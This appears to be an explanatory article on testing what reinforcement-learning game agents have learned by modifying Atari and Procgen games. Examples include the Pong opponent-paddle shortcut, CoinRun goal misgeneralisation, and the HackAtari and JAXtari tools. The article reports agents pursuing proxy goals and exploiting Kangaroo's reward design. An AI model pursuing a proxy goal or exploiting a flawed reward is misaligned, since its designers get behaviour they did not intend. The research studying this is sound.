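# Judging what a game-playing agent has learned by its behaviour in modified games

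## What is a behavioural test of what a game-playing agent has learned?

A behavioural test of a game-playing agent is an experiment in which a researcher changes a game and observes how a trained agent plays the changed version. The agent is a program that has learned to play by trial and error. The change may be slight, such as a new colour for the ball, or it may alter the rules, for example by adding gravity. If the agent still plays well, adapting when the change requires it, that is some evidence that it has learned how the game works, whereas much worse play is some evidence that it has not. Much of this research uses reinforcement learning and the games of the Atari 2600, an early home video console.

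### Reinforcement learning in one game

In Pong, two paddles knock a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. The game state is the set of variables behind the picture, which are the position of each paddle, the position and speed of the ball, and the score. At every step the agent picks an action (up, down or stay), the game moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward equal to the change in score, so a point won is worth 1 and a point lost is worth −1. Researchers write such a game as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s′|s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function and a distribution of starting states.

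The agent's policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. The agent takes action π(s) when the game is in state s, although most agents receive only the picture of s. Some policies give a probability for each action instead of a single choice. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one game from start to finish. In most games the return is the score.

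Training adjusts the policy to increase the return. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) showed that a neural network could do this from the screen alone, without access to the game state. The network's input was the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, because a single image does not show which way a ball is moving. From these it estimated Q(s, a) for each possible action, which is the future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. Later rewards are reduced by a factor γ at each step, so the return from time t is r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} and so on to the end of the game.

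After a move, the training program compares the old estimate Q(s, a) with r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. Mnih and colleagues lowered the share of random moves from 100% to 10% over the first million frames and trained for ten million frames in all. The procedure includes no description of a ball or a paddle, so anything the network learns to encode about them is there because it improved the network's estimates of future reward.

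The method beat all earlier ones on six of seven games and a human expert on three. Mnih and colleagues tested each agent in the same unmodified game it had trained on. They used one network design for all seven games, but Plaat notes in the textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

Researchers made a habit of testing agents in the same environments they had trained them in. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples and researchers then score it on examples they have held back. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call success in the training environment "repetition" and rank it as the weakest form of generalisation.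 Researchers can't tell from a high score in the training environment how the agent achieved it, and behavioural tests are one attempt to find out.

### Three things called interpretability

Questions about what a network has learned are usually called questions of interpretability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that the term covers several distinct ideas and that anyone claiming interpretability should define it first. For game-playing agents, it helps to distinguish between a policy that people can read, an explanation of a network's internals, and a supported claim about what a policy responds to.

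A readable policy for Pong might be to move the paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. Anyone can work out by hand what an agent with this policy will do. Lipton calls this general property transparency, and its strictest form simulatability, which means that a person could step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Using a decision tree or a list of rules does not guarantee simulatability, because a deep tree or an unwieldy list may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

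Most game-playing networks are not readable in this way, so researchers try to explain them after training. They often use a saliency map, an image that marks the parts of the input to which the network's output is most sensitive. Lipton warns that such a map describes the network's behaviour only around one input, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Explaining an opaque model is a separate task from designing a readable one, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, criticises review papers for repeatedly conflating the two.

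A behavioural test checks a claim about what an agent responds to by changing the game, without examining the agent's network. For example, to test whether a Pong agent places its paddle according to where the opponent's paddle is, a researcher can hide the opponent's paddle, leave the ball alone, and see whether the agent still meets the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes this case from earlier work. Pong's built-in opponent follows the ball by a fixed rule, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Trained agents had been using the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball was, and their performance dropped when the opponent was invisible or moved differently. Importance maps did not reveal this, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles and so suggested that the agents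 were tracking all three.

Behavioural tests bear directly only on claims of this last sort. They do not make a policy readable or show which part of a network produces the behaviour. Whether they measure interpretability is open to dispute, because the standard definitions differ. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. It proposes evaluating explanations with experts on real tasks, with lay people on simplified tasks, or, without people, by a formal proxy for their quality. A score in a modified game of Pong contains no explanation to evaluate. The paper also lists robustness separately, among the properties that an interpretable system would help people to check. Lipton similarly treats the transfer of skills to unfamiliar situations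 as a reason for wanting interpretability. On these definitions, an agent could pass every behavioural test without being interpretable.

The stricter usage of "interpretable" seems preferable, though there is a case for the looser one. Lipton allows that an interpretation can be informative without revealing how a model works, and a well-tested claim about what affects a policy is informative. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest an experiment that asks people what would have to change in an input for the output to change, which is close to what a behavioural test finds out. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (Volz and Naujoks, 2020) goes further and calls benchmark results interpretable if they allow conclusions about how an agent behaves under different conditions. But that describes the experiment and does not make the agent any easier to understand. Calling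 a measure computed from game scores an "interpretability score" wrongly suggests that somebody can now explain the policy, so "behavioural measure" is a better term.

### Robustness, invariance, equivariance and generalisation

Researchers also use several words for distinct ways an agent can cope with a changed game. Breakout is useful for showing the differences. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), a reimplementation of Atari games that researchers can easily modify, provides versions of Breakout with a recoloured ball, a larger or smaller paddle, a ball that drifts steadily to the right, a ball that gravity pulls down, and a ball that always moves at top speed. Here, g is a modification and g(s) is the state s after the modification. The agents described below are imaginary.

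Robustness means keeping up performance when the game changes within a stated range. Let J(π, M) be the average return of policy π in game M. The policy is robust over a set of modifications G if

J(π, g(M)) ≥ J(π, M) − ε for every g in G,

where ε is the loss that the researcher is willing to tolerate. Without a named G and a named ε the word conveys very little. The definition also concerns results alone, and the agent may reach them by any route.

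Invariance concerns actions. A policy is invariant under g if

π(g(s)) = π(s),

that is, if it chooses the same action before and after the change. This is desirable only when g does not affect which action is best. Recolouring is the standard case: Kirk and colleagues give the example of an agent that stacks blocks and should carry on as before with blocks of a new colour, since colour has no effect on how blocks behave. Now take a Breakout agent that waits under the landing spot when the ball has its usual colour, and rushes there at the last moment when the ball is red. It returns every ball either way. The agent is robust to recolouring without being invariant under it. The distinction is easy to lose in the literature, because Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues use "performance invariance" for an unchanged score, which is a matter of robustness.

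The equation can also hold when it should not. If the ball starts drifting to the right and the agent keeps making the same moves as before, the agent is invariant under the drift and will miss the ball.

Equivariance covers changes under which the right action changes too, in a predictable way:

π(g(s)) = g(π(s)).

On the right-hand side, g acts on the action. Suppose g mirrors the Breakout screen left to right. An equivariant policy that moves left in the original position then moves right in the mirrored one. This is desirable if the mirrored game follows the same rules and gives the same rewards, because every course of play from s then has a mirror image from g(s) with the same return. So Q\*(g(s), g(a)) = Q\*(s, a), where Q\* is the value of an action under the best possible play. This means that if left is best in s, right is best in g(s). When two actions are equally good, an excellent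 policy may still break the symmetry, so a single mismatch does not prove a mistake.

Invariance is the special case in which g leaves the actions unchanged. An agent can be invariant to one change but lack equivariance for another. For example, it might ignore the colour of the ball but, on a mirrored screen, keep heading for the side where it used to open a gap in the bricks.

Neither equation measures how well an agent plays. A Breakout agent that never moves its paddle satisfies both for recolouring and for mirroring, since mirroring swaps left and right but leaves the action of staying still unchanged. Researchers therefore have to consider the return alongside the equations.

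Generalisation means performing well in situations that the agent did not meet in training, and it is zero-shot if the agent gets no further training before the test. The measure is the average of J(π, M) over games M outside the training set. Kirk and colleagues describe the test in Procgen, a suite of games whose levels a program generates. The agent trains on 200 levels of a game and is then scored on the full range of levels. Some researchers report the generalisation gap, which is the difference between training and test performance. Kirk and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement. A model that does no better than chance in both has a gap of zero, and a small gap may also mean that the test was easier.

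An agent trained with every paddle width from the smallest to the largest may well keep its score across that range. This makes it robust to paddle width, but it is not evidence of generalisation, because the agent has already met all of those widths. It may still fail when gravity changes. Equivariance does not guarantee generalisation either. An engineer can build mirror symmetry into a network so that the equation for mirroring holds by construction, but the agent may still miss every ball that travels faster than those it trained on.

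Witty and colleagues sort the valid states of a game into three groups by how unfamiliar they are to the agent: states it reaches by following its own policy, states some other policy could reach, and states no play could reach from the normal start. They call good performance in these groups repetition, interpolation and extrapolation, respectively. Performance is good if the agent's estimate of future reward is close to what it then collects, and what it collects is close to the best possible. Extrapolation matters most when the tester has no training record, because the agent may have visited any state that play can reach during training.

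### From behaviour to structure

Witty and colleagues illustrate the idea with Amidar, a game in which players walk along the lines of a grid, earn reward the first time they cross each line segment, and must avoid five enemies. They filled in one segment before the game started. No ordinary game begins like that. The change leaves the agent at least as close to finishing the level, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude. They propose that an agent that did well in such states "could be rightfully viewed as having mastered their environment".

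Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues apply much the same reasoning to a larger set of games. They train agents only on the unmodified versions, then test them on modified ones without further training. They treat the change in performance as a proxy for whether the agents have learned the causal structure of the task or rules of thumb that work in one configuration of the game.

The inference starts from the environment structure, meaning the objects, rules and causal relations that determine what happens in a game and which actions are good. From this structure, the researcher works out whether and how good play should change under a given modification, then makes the modification and compares the agent's actions or scores with that expectation. If they agree, the researcher concludes that the policy reflects the structure. If they don't, the researcher concludes that the policy depends on a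 shortcut, a cue that accompanied the right action in training but didn't make it right.

Agreement supports the claim about structure only if no shortcut would have produced the same behaviour in the modified games. Disagreement counts against the agent only if the modified game still fairly tests what the agent could have learned from the original. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues caution that some modifications change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy.

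## Why does a high score not show that an agent has learned how a game works?

A score reflects only the situations an agent met while playing. An agent that has learned how the game works and one that has learned a shortcut may act the same way in all of those situations, and differ only in ones that never came up.

### The argument from unvisited states

An episode is a sequence of states and actions: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. If π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s, then the probability that it produces a particular episode is

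p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · T(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · T(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …

where p(s₀) is the probability of the starting state. The game fixes p and T. The policy enters only through its choices in states that occur in the episode. The expected return is the average return over all possible episodes, weighted by these probabilities, so the policy's choices in states it never reaches have no effect on it.

Two policies may choose the same actions in every state that either can reach. Because they also start in the same states, they reach every later state with the same probability, so their expected returns are equal. No number of ordinary games will distinguish them, even if they would act differently in every other state.

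Training may also fail to distinguish the two policies. An agent in training makes some random moves, so it visits more states than the finished policy does, but those moves help only if they can lead to a state where the two policies would earn different rewards. If they cannot, the reward does not favour either policy, and the outcome depends on which is easier to learn with the given algorithm and network.

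A weaker version of the argument applies when revealing situations do occur in training, but rarely. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) develop this version for games with many levels. They compare the true goal, the reward the designer intends, with a proxy goal, a different reward function that calls for the same behaviour in most training levels. A level is "distinguishing" if a policy can be perfect by the proxy goal and still fall more than a fixed amount C short of the best possible true return. In the remaining levels, any policy that is perfect by the proxy goal is also perfect by the true one.

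Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing levels. A policy that always pursues the proxy goal loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is at most α. In practice, training only finds a policy within some margin ε of the best, and the proxy policy falls within that margin if α ≤ ε. If the share of distinguishing levels is β when the agent is later used, the same policy can lose more than βC on average. With α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, it loses at most 0.01 in training but can lose more than 0.45 afterwards. The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it.

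### A ball in five columns

Imagine a game in which a ball falls in one of five columns, chosen at random, and the agent scores a point by moving its paddle to that column. The opponent's paddle is also on the screen, and in training it is always in the ball's column. One policy, the ball-follower, moves to the ball's column, while another, the paddle-follower, moves to the column of the opponent's paddle.

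There are 25 combinations of ball column and opponent column, but only the five in which the columns match occur in training. In those five, the policy that follows the ball and the policy that follows the opponent's paddle make the same move, so both catch every ball. A researcher then changes the game by placing the opponent's paddle in a random column. The ball-follower still catches every ball, but the paddle-follower catches the ball only when the columns match, which is one time in five.

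In each of the 20 combinations that never occur in training, a policy could go to any of the five columns without changing its training score. This means that 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, policies catch every ball in training. Only one of them catches every ball wherever the opponent stands, and believing that the agent has learned this policy requires a reason other than the score. A general preference for simple rules is not enough, because following the opponent's paddle is as simple as following the ball.

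Suppose the opponent's paddle stands in a random column in 1% of training rounds. An agent that follows the paddle misses the ball in four fifths of those rounds, so it still scores 99.2%. A researcher could easily attribute the missing 0.8% to unfinished training.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The Pong agents that used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball were much like the paddle-follower. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues discovered this shortcut while building agents whose decisions people could read (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024). Each agent receives a list of objects and their properties instead of pixels. Fixed functions compute relations from the list, such as the distance between two objects, and a small neural network learns to choose actions based on these relations. The researchers then convert the network into a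 decision tree so they can trace the comparisons behind any action.

In one Pong position, the tree chose its action based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and seemed largely to ignore the ball. The researchers looked closely at the opponent's movement only after seeing this, and found that it follows the ball with a small delay. They had a random player play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996. They also suggest that an agent might prefer the paddle as a cue because the ball flickers on the screen.

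This was not apparent from the scores. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so the final score difference is between −21 and 21. The readable agents averaged 17.2 and conventional networks trained on pixels averaged 16.4, while a human player averaged 14.6 and random play averaged −20.7. When the opponent was invisible but still playing, both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play.

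Hiding the opponent also makes the picture unfamiliar, and a network might fail for that reason alone. Another modification keeps the opponent visible but freezes it after it returns the ball, which is when the agent most needs to know where the ball is going. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) tested this on agents trained from pixels. The agents' average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6, while random play scored −20.1. Agents trained on the changed version from the start reached 18.1, so it was not harder to learn. Human volunteers, who were poor at both versions, averaged −13.7 on the original and −12.2 on the changed one.

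Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues also trained readable agents without the opponent in their list of objects. These agents scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could play when the opponent was invisible. They won by hitting steep shots that the opponent has trouble reaching. Agents can therefore get nearly the same score in ordinary Pong whether or not they need to see the opponent.

Pong does not match the five-column game exactly. Because of the delay, the opponent's paddle is sometimes slightly off the ball's height, so an agent that relies on the paddle presumably does slightly worse. The weaker argument probably applies to Pong, because this disadvantage is too small for training to remove the shortcut. Random moves would not have helped much either, since the opponent follows the ball however the agent plays.

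Blüml and colleagues argue that altering the game is the only way to demonstrate such shortcuts explicitly in agents with black-box neural network policies. In Pong, reading a decision tree first raised the suspicion of a shortcut, and tests in modified games then showed that black-box networks had the same weakness.

### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

The Pong agents could no longer play once their cue was gone. An agent can also keep its skills in a changed game and use them to do the wrong thing. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced to measure how well agents generalise. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles stand in between, and touching one kills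 the character. A program generates the levels, so there is no fixed course for an agent to memorise.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always against the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents in levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The training levels had varied enough in layout and obstacles to teach the agents to get through new levels, but because the coin was always at the end, running to the right had earned the same reward as collecting the coin.

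This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but behaves as though it were pursuing a goal other than the one its reward specified. Langosco and colleagues contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible, for example by getting stuck. A "goal" here is a description of behaviour, and more than one description may fit. The CoinRun agents might have been heading right, or heading for the wall that the coin used to be beside. The researchers tested this by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it carried on through, which supports the view that the agents were heading right.

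The same agents had a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the training of the policy. Its estimate was highest when the character was at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. So the policy and the critic depended on different substitutes for the coin.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A policy that picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The researchers think the agent's skill at avoiding obstacles may explain the difference of 3.6 percentage points, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. Their results call for some caution because they promote a proprietary training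 method as the solution, and their figures differ considerably from those of Langosco and colleagues, who used another baseline. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy would miss the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. Their agents missed it somewhat less often than that, so the coin may have had a slight influence.

Two agents can get similar robustness scores for different reasons. Imagine an agent that heads straight for every coin but dies on the way in 41% of levels. It would score about the same as the real agent, which runs past coins and picks up 59% of them by accident. The imaginary agent needs to get better at avoiding obstacles, while the real one needs training levels in which the coin is somewhere else. To tell them apart, a researcher has to record whether each episode ended with the coin, at the end of the level without it, or in death or a dead end. The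 researcher also needs a baseline that ignores the coin, because 59% is hard to interpret without one.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal criterion. For a path τ through the game, let p_agt(τ) be its probability averaged over policies that pursue some reward function, and p_dev(τ) its probability averaged over arbitrary rules that link observations to actions. An agent shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the test is low but p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ), meaning that a goal explains its path better than an arbitrary rule does. They tried the criterion on artificial paths in a 20 by 20 grid. Paths that led directly to the goal's former position were classed as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so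 in CoinRun they judged the agents by watching them and running follow-up tests such as the permeable wall.

In CoinRun, agents missed the coin much less often when it was randomly placed in 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. So rare exceptions can be enough to change what an agent learns, even though training can miss them under the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

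Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and these agents went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then let the cheese appear in increasingly large areas around the corner during training, but the agents kept using location as a cue until the area was quite large. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

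Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a remedy based on regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. The training procedure looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and trains it on those, instead of drawing levels from a fixed mix. In the five-column game, it would put the opponent's paddle in the wrong column as soon as the agent came to rely on the paddle's position. They prove that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, current methods of this kind were more robust to goal misgeneralisation than ordinary training but did not always prevent it. The remedy also requires correctly rewarded levels in which the true goal and the proxy require different behaviour, and unmodified Pong has almost none.

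A badly chosen reward is a different problem from misgeneralisation. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tend to stay there and punch. They have not misgeneralised, because the score favours what they are doing. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues saw agents exploit the same shortcut in their independent reimplementation of Kangaroo, so it appears to come from the game's design and not from a quirk of the original software.

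### Is a shortcut that always works a defect?

One might object that the Pong agents did their task, which was to win at Pong. In that game the opponent's paddle is a good guide to the ball, perhaps a better one than the flickering ball itself, and nothing in the reward ruled out using it. On this view, a researcher who freezes the opponent has created a different game and is faulting the agent for not having been trained on it. People rely on regularities too. A driver who sets off at a green light is counting on the cross traffic having a red one, and nobody would say that the driver doesn't understand driving.

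This reply is correct for some purposes. In the terms of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, an agent used on the same mix of levels it trained on has β = α, so a shortcut that hardly lowered its score in training will have almost no effect on its score afterwards. The shortcut doesn't matter to someone who wants the highest score in a fixed game, a comparison of how fast learning algorithms raise that score, or a computer player for that one game. But the game has to stay the same in every respect the shortcut depends on. In Pong this includes the program that moves the opponent. An agent that beats the built-in opponent by watching its paddle might do badly against a person who waits in the middle and moves late.

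Some shortcuts may fail even in an unchanged game. *Bad Habits* (Suau et al., 2023) shows that an agent's own routine can create misleading correlations. Suppose an agent always enters a room from the left. It may learn to turn right on entering without looking for the door, and then fail in the same unmodified game when a random move makes it enter from above. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes generalisation to other paths through the same environment from generalisation to environments with different rewards, observations or dynamics. The Pong shortcut works on every path through the unchanged game, because the opponent always follows the ball, but a habit like turning right is reliable only while the agent stays on its usual path.

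The reply does not justify treating the score as evidence of what the agent has learned. Blüml and colleagues point out that a well-known 2015 paper on Atari agents spoke of using representations of the screen to "generalize past experience to new situations". That is a claim about situations outside training. Saying that a Pong agent has learned to track the ball is also such a claim, because it implies that the agent would still return the ball if the opponent stood somewhere else. Games in which the opponent always follows the ball cannot test this. The reply is also of little use when an agent will work in conditions its designers cannot fully anticipate. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may then be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can cause worse outcomes than an incapable one.

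It is fair to ask testers to say what the agent should have learned. In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents by rewarding them for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then had them choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agents went to the gem 89% of the time. This shows that colour affected their choice more than shape did, but it is a mistake only if the designer wanted them to seek lines. The training reward was equally consistent with wanting them to seek yellow things.

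## How is a game changed to find out what an agent relies on?

To tell a shortcut from the intended skill, a researcher needs situations in which the two lead to different actions. Ordinary play rarely produces these situations, but the researcher can create them by letting a person or another program play for a while, or by editing the game.

### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues classify states as on-policy, off-policy or unreachable. On-policy states are those the agent meets with probability above a small threshold α when it follows its own policy. Off-policy states are those that only some other policy reaches with probability above α. Unreachable states are the remaining states in which the game's rules still determine what happens next. This condition excludes a screen of random pixels, which doesn't correspond to any state of the game.

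The exact definitions of interpolation and extrapolation use three quantities. Let q̂(s, a) be the agent's estimate of the future reward after action a in state s, q_π(s, a) the reward it collects on average if it takes a and then follows π, and q\*(s, a) the most that any policy could collect. An agent interpolates well if

|q̂(s, a) − q_π(s, a)| < δ and q\*(s, a) − q_π(s, a) < β

for every action in every off-policy state, where δ and β are small tolerances. It extrapolates well if the same holds in every unreachable state. The conditions for repetition compare the values of on-policy states when the agent chooses its own action, and leave its other actions aside.

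Witty and colleagues use an agent that crosses a grid to show why extrapolation needs its own definition. The agent always starts from the same cell and moves one column to the right at every step, either straight or diagonally. It can never reach the upper left corner, although it could get to the goal from there. If the agent stores a separate value for each cell, it can learn the correct values of all reachable cells by visiting them, and will then meet the definitions of repetition and interpolation. But most people would not say that it generalises, since it cannot estimate the value of a cell it has never visited.

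There are three common ways to put an agent in an off-policy state, none of which requires access to the game's code. One is to let the agent play for n steps, force it to take k random actions, and then let it continue. Witty and colleagues used n from 100 to 900 and k of 10 or 20. Another is a human start, in which the agent takes over from a recorded human game. Witty and colleagues had four people play 30 games each. The third is an agent swap, in which the agent takes over from another trained agent, such as one with a smaller network.

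These methods have pitfalls. The other player may pass through the same states as the agent, and then the researcher is measuring repetition again. Random actions may end the game before the agent regains control. A state from somebody else's game differs from the agent's usual states in many ways at once, so if the agent fails, the researcher can't tell which difference caused it.

A researcher can edit the game state to change one thing at a time and to create states that cannot arise in normal play. In Amidar, Witty and colleagues removed between one and four of the five enemies, moved one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, added a line segment, filled in up to four segments, or changed the player's starting position. They made every edit before play began and did not change the rules, so the agent could later return to familiar states. Changing the rules, such as by adding gravity to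 Breakout, may alter the best action in every state. Witty and colleagues treat such changes separately, as transfer learning.

### Editing the state and editing the picture

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) classifies changes to a game by whether they affect the pixels, the game state, or the concept the researcher is asking about.

A distortion changes only the pixels. For example, it might add faint noise to a Breakout screen but leave the ball, paddle and bricks where they are. A semantics-preserving change alters the game state but keeps the concept being tested intact. To test whether an agent aims at gaps in the bricks, a researcher could reflect the board from left to right, which moves the gap without closing it.

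A "fat-hand" change unintentionally alters something else that matters. The term comes from causal modelling, and Atrey and colleagues give the example of teleporting the player to a new position. If a researcher moves the Amidar player next to an enemy to see whether it will flee, the move also changes which unfilled segments are nearby, so the player may turn round for a reason unrelated to the enemy. Whether an edit counts as fat-hand also depends on the question being asked, since the same move would be fine for testing whether the agent can play from any position.

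A game draws its screen from the game state by a fixed procedure. When a researcher edits the state, the game draws the new picture and play continues from the change, so a ball moved to the left will hit the bricks on the left. If the researcher instead paints over the ball in the image, the ball stays in the game and keeps moving. The picture may then match no state of the game, and Atrey and colleagues point out that the network's output may not be well defined for such a picture. If the agent plays badly, the cause may be the unusual image.

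Editing only what the agent sees is still the right choice for some questions. Researchers hid the opponent in Pong from the agent while the opponent went on playing as before, which removed the information in its image without altering the match. Pixel edits can also imitate state edits. Atrey and colleagues note that a researcher without an editable game could paint the bricks of Breakout in new places, though this is more tedious.

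### Rewritten games and edited memory

Most Atari research uses the Arcade Learning Environment, software that runs the original games on an emulated console. The games' source code is not available, so researchers have modified the games either by rewriting them or by editing the console's memory while a game is running.

Witty and colleagues used the first approach with Intervenidar, a version of Amidar in which users can place the player and enemies anywhere and choose which of the 88 line segments are already filled. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) did the same in *Toybox* for Breakout, Amidar and the first level of Space Invaders. A researcher can pause a Toybox game at any frame, export its state, edit it and resume.

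A rewritten game may differ from the original. Tosch and colleagues had no formal specification to work from, and found that Atari's manual for Breakout mentions a row of bricks that does not exist. For each game, they checked their version by training 30 agents on it and 30 on the original, then comparing the scores and rankings.

Some games are also hard to edit because of how they work. In the original Amidar, the enemies seem to follow a lookup table that gives their position at each moment. If a researcher moves an enemy next to the player, it jumps back to its position in the table at the next step. Toybox therefore also includes enemies whose next move depends on where they are, including some that chase the player on sight. An agent trained against the lookup table and tested with these enemies faces new movement rules as well as a new position.

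Delfosse and colleagues built HackAtari, which keeps the original game programs and edits their memory. They worked out which memory cells hold which properties of the objects on screen. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Setting cells 33 to 43 to a single value makes the cars drive at the same speed. HackAtari can apply these edits at every step or only at the start of an episode, and it can also replace the reward.

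The method works only for properties that are stored in memory. The positions of the ladders in Kangaroo are not, so HackAtari can remove the monkeys but can't move the ladders. Some edits also have effects that their names don't make clear. According to *Modifications*, HackAtari's list of available changes, stray projectiles can still kill the player in Seaquest after all enemies have gone. The "no danger" version of Space Invaders stops enemy fire but also removes the player's shields. In River Raid, straightening the river may leave objects where the player can't reach them. A researcher who overlooks these effects makes a fat-hand change, altering more than intended.

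In JAXtari (2026), Delfosse and colleagues returned to rewriting games, programming more than 45 of them in JAX, a Python library for fast computation on graphics processors. Researchers can change rules and images, including the position of Kangaroo's ladders, before the game starts, or adjust the state after each step.

To check the rewritten games, the developers used one language model to extract the rules from manuals and documentation, and another to compare the code with those rules. People then played the original and rewritten versions side by side. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo and can reverse the direction of a row of ice floes by giving up one block. Comparing the code with the rules revealed that the player no longer lost a block for this once the igloo was complete, and human players confirmed that the original game works the same way.

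JAXtari still differs slightly from the original games in timing, collisions and random numbers. Delfosse and colleagues consider trained networks so sensitive to these details that an agent can't be moved directly from the originals to JAXtari. Researchers therefore have to train and test an agent in the same version. If they find that a JAXtari agent has learned a shortcut, they still need to check whether agents trained on the original game have learned it too.

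### Freezing the opponent in Pong

The modification that exposed the Pong shortcut holds the opponent's paddle still while the ball approaches the agent. To make it, Delfosse and colleagues had to find the memory cell that controls the paddle. Cells 21 and 50 both contain the paddle's height, so reading the memory would not have shown which one to change. Writing to cell 21 moves the paddle, but writing to cell 50 has no effect because the program doesn't use that value and overwrites it at the next step.

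HackAtari then keeps track of the ball. At each step it compares the ball's position with its previous position to find out which way it is travelling:

1. While the ball moves towards the opponent, HackAtari leaves the memory alone and the opponent follows the ball as usual.
2. When the opponent hits the ball, HackAtari stores the height of the paddle at that moment.
3. While the ball moves towards the agent, HackAtari writes the stored height into cell 21 at every step, which cancels any move by the opponent.
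4. When the agent returns the ball, HackAtari stops writing and the opponent can move again.

The ball, the scoring and the agent's own paddle work as before. The opponent now starts each chase from wherever it last hit the ball, which should make it easier to beat, if anything. A drop in the agent's score is therefore hard to blame on a stronger opponent. If the agent uses the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, it should wait near the height at which the opponent last hit the ball.

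HackAtari has other versions that break the same link in different ways. One adds random disturbances to the opponent's movements. Another makes the opponent move in parallel with the agent, so the agent can learn only its own position from the opponent's paddle. If an agent fails in all these versions, each time by going where the opponent's paddle would lead it, that is much stronger evidence of the shortcut than a low score in one of them. In JAXtari, a researcher can freeze the opponent by adding "lazy_enemy" to the command that creates the game.

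### A push in the middle of an episode

Some questions require a single change at a particular moment. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) used one in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* to find out where an agent keeps information it needs later. Their agents walk up a wide corridor that ends in a turn to the left or right. A patch of grass at the start means the reward is on the left, and a patch of sand means it is on the right. The agents can see only one tile around them, so the patch is out of sight by the time they have to turn.

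An agent could store the cue in its internal memory. It could also use its position as an external memory, by walking along the left wall after seeing grass and the right wall after seeing sand, then turning at the end towards whichever wall is beside it. Both methods work, and the researchers could not have told them apart by watching.

The researchers tested one agent with an internal memory and one without. In undisturbed runs, both went to the correct end at least 97% of the time. In other runs, chosen at random, they let the agent see the cue and walk three steps, then pushed it to the opposite wall. An agent that remembers the cue should cross back, while one that relies on the wall should carry on to the wrong end.

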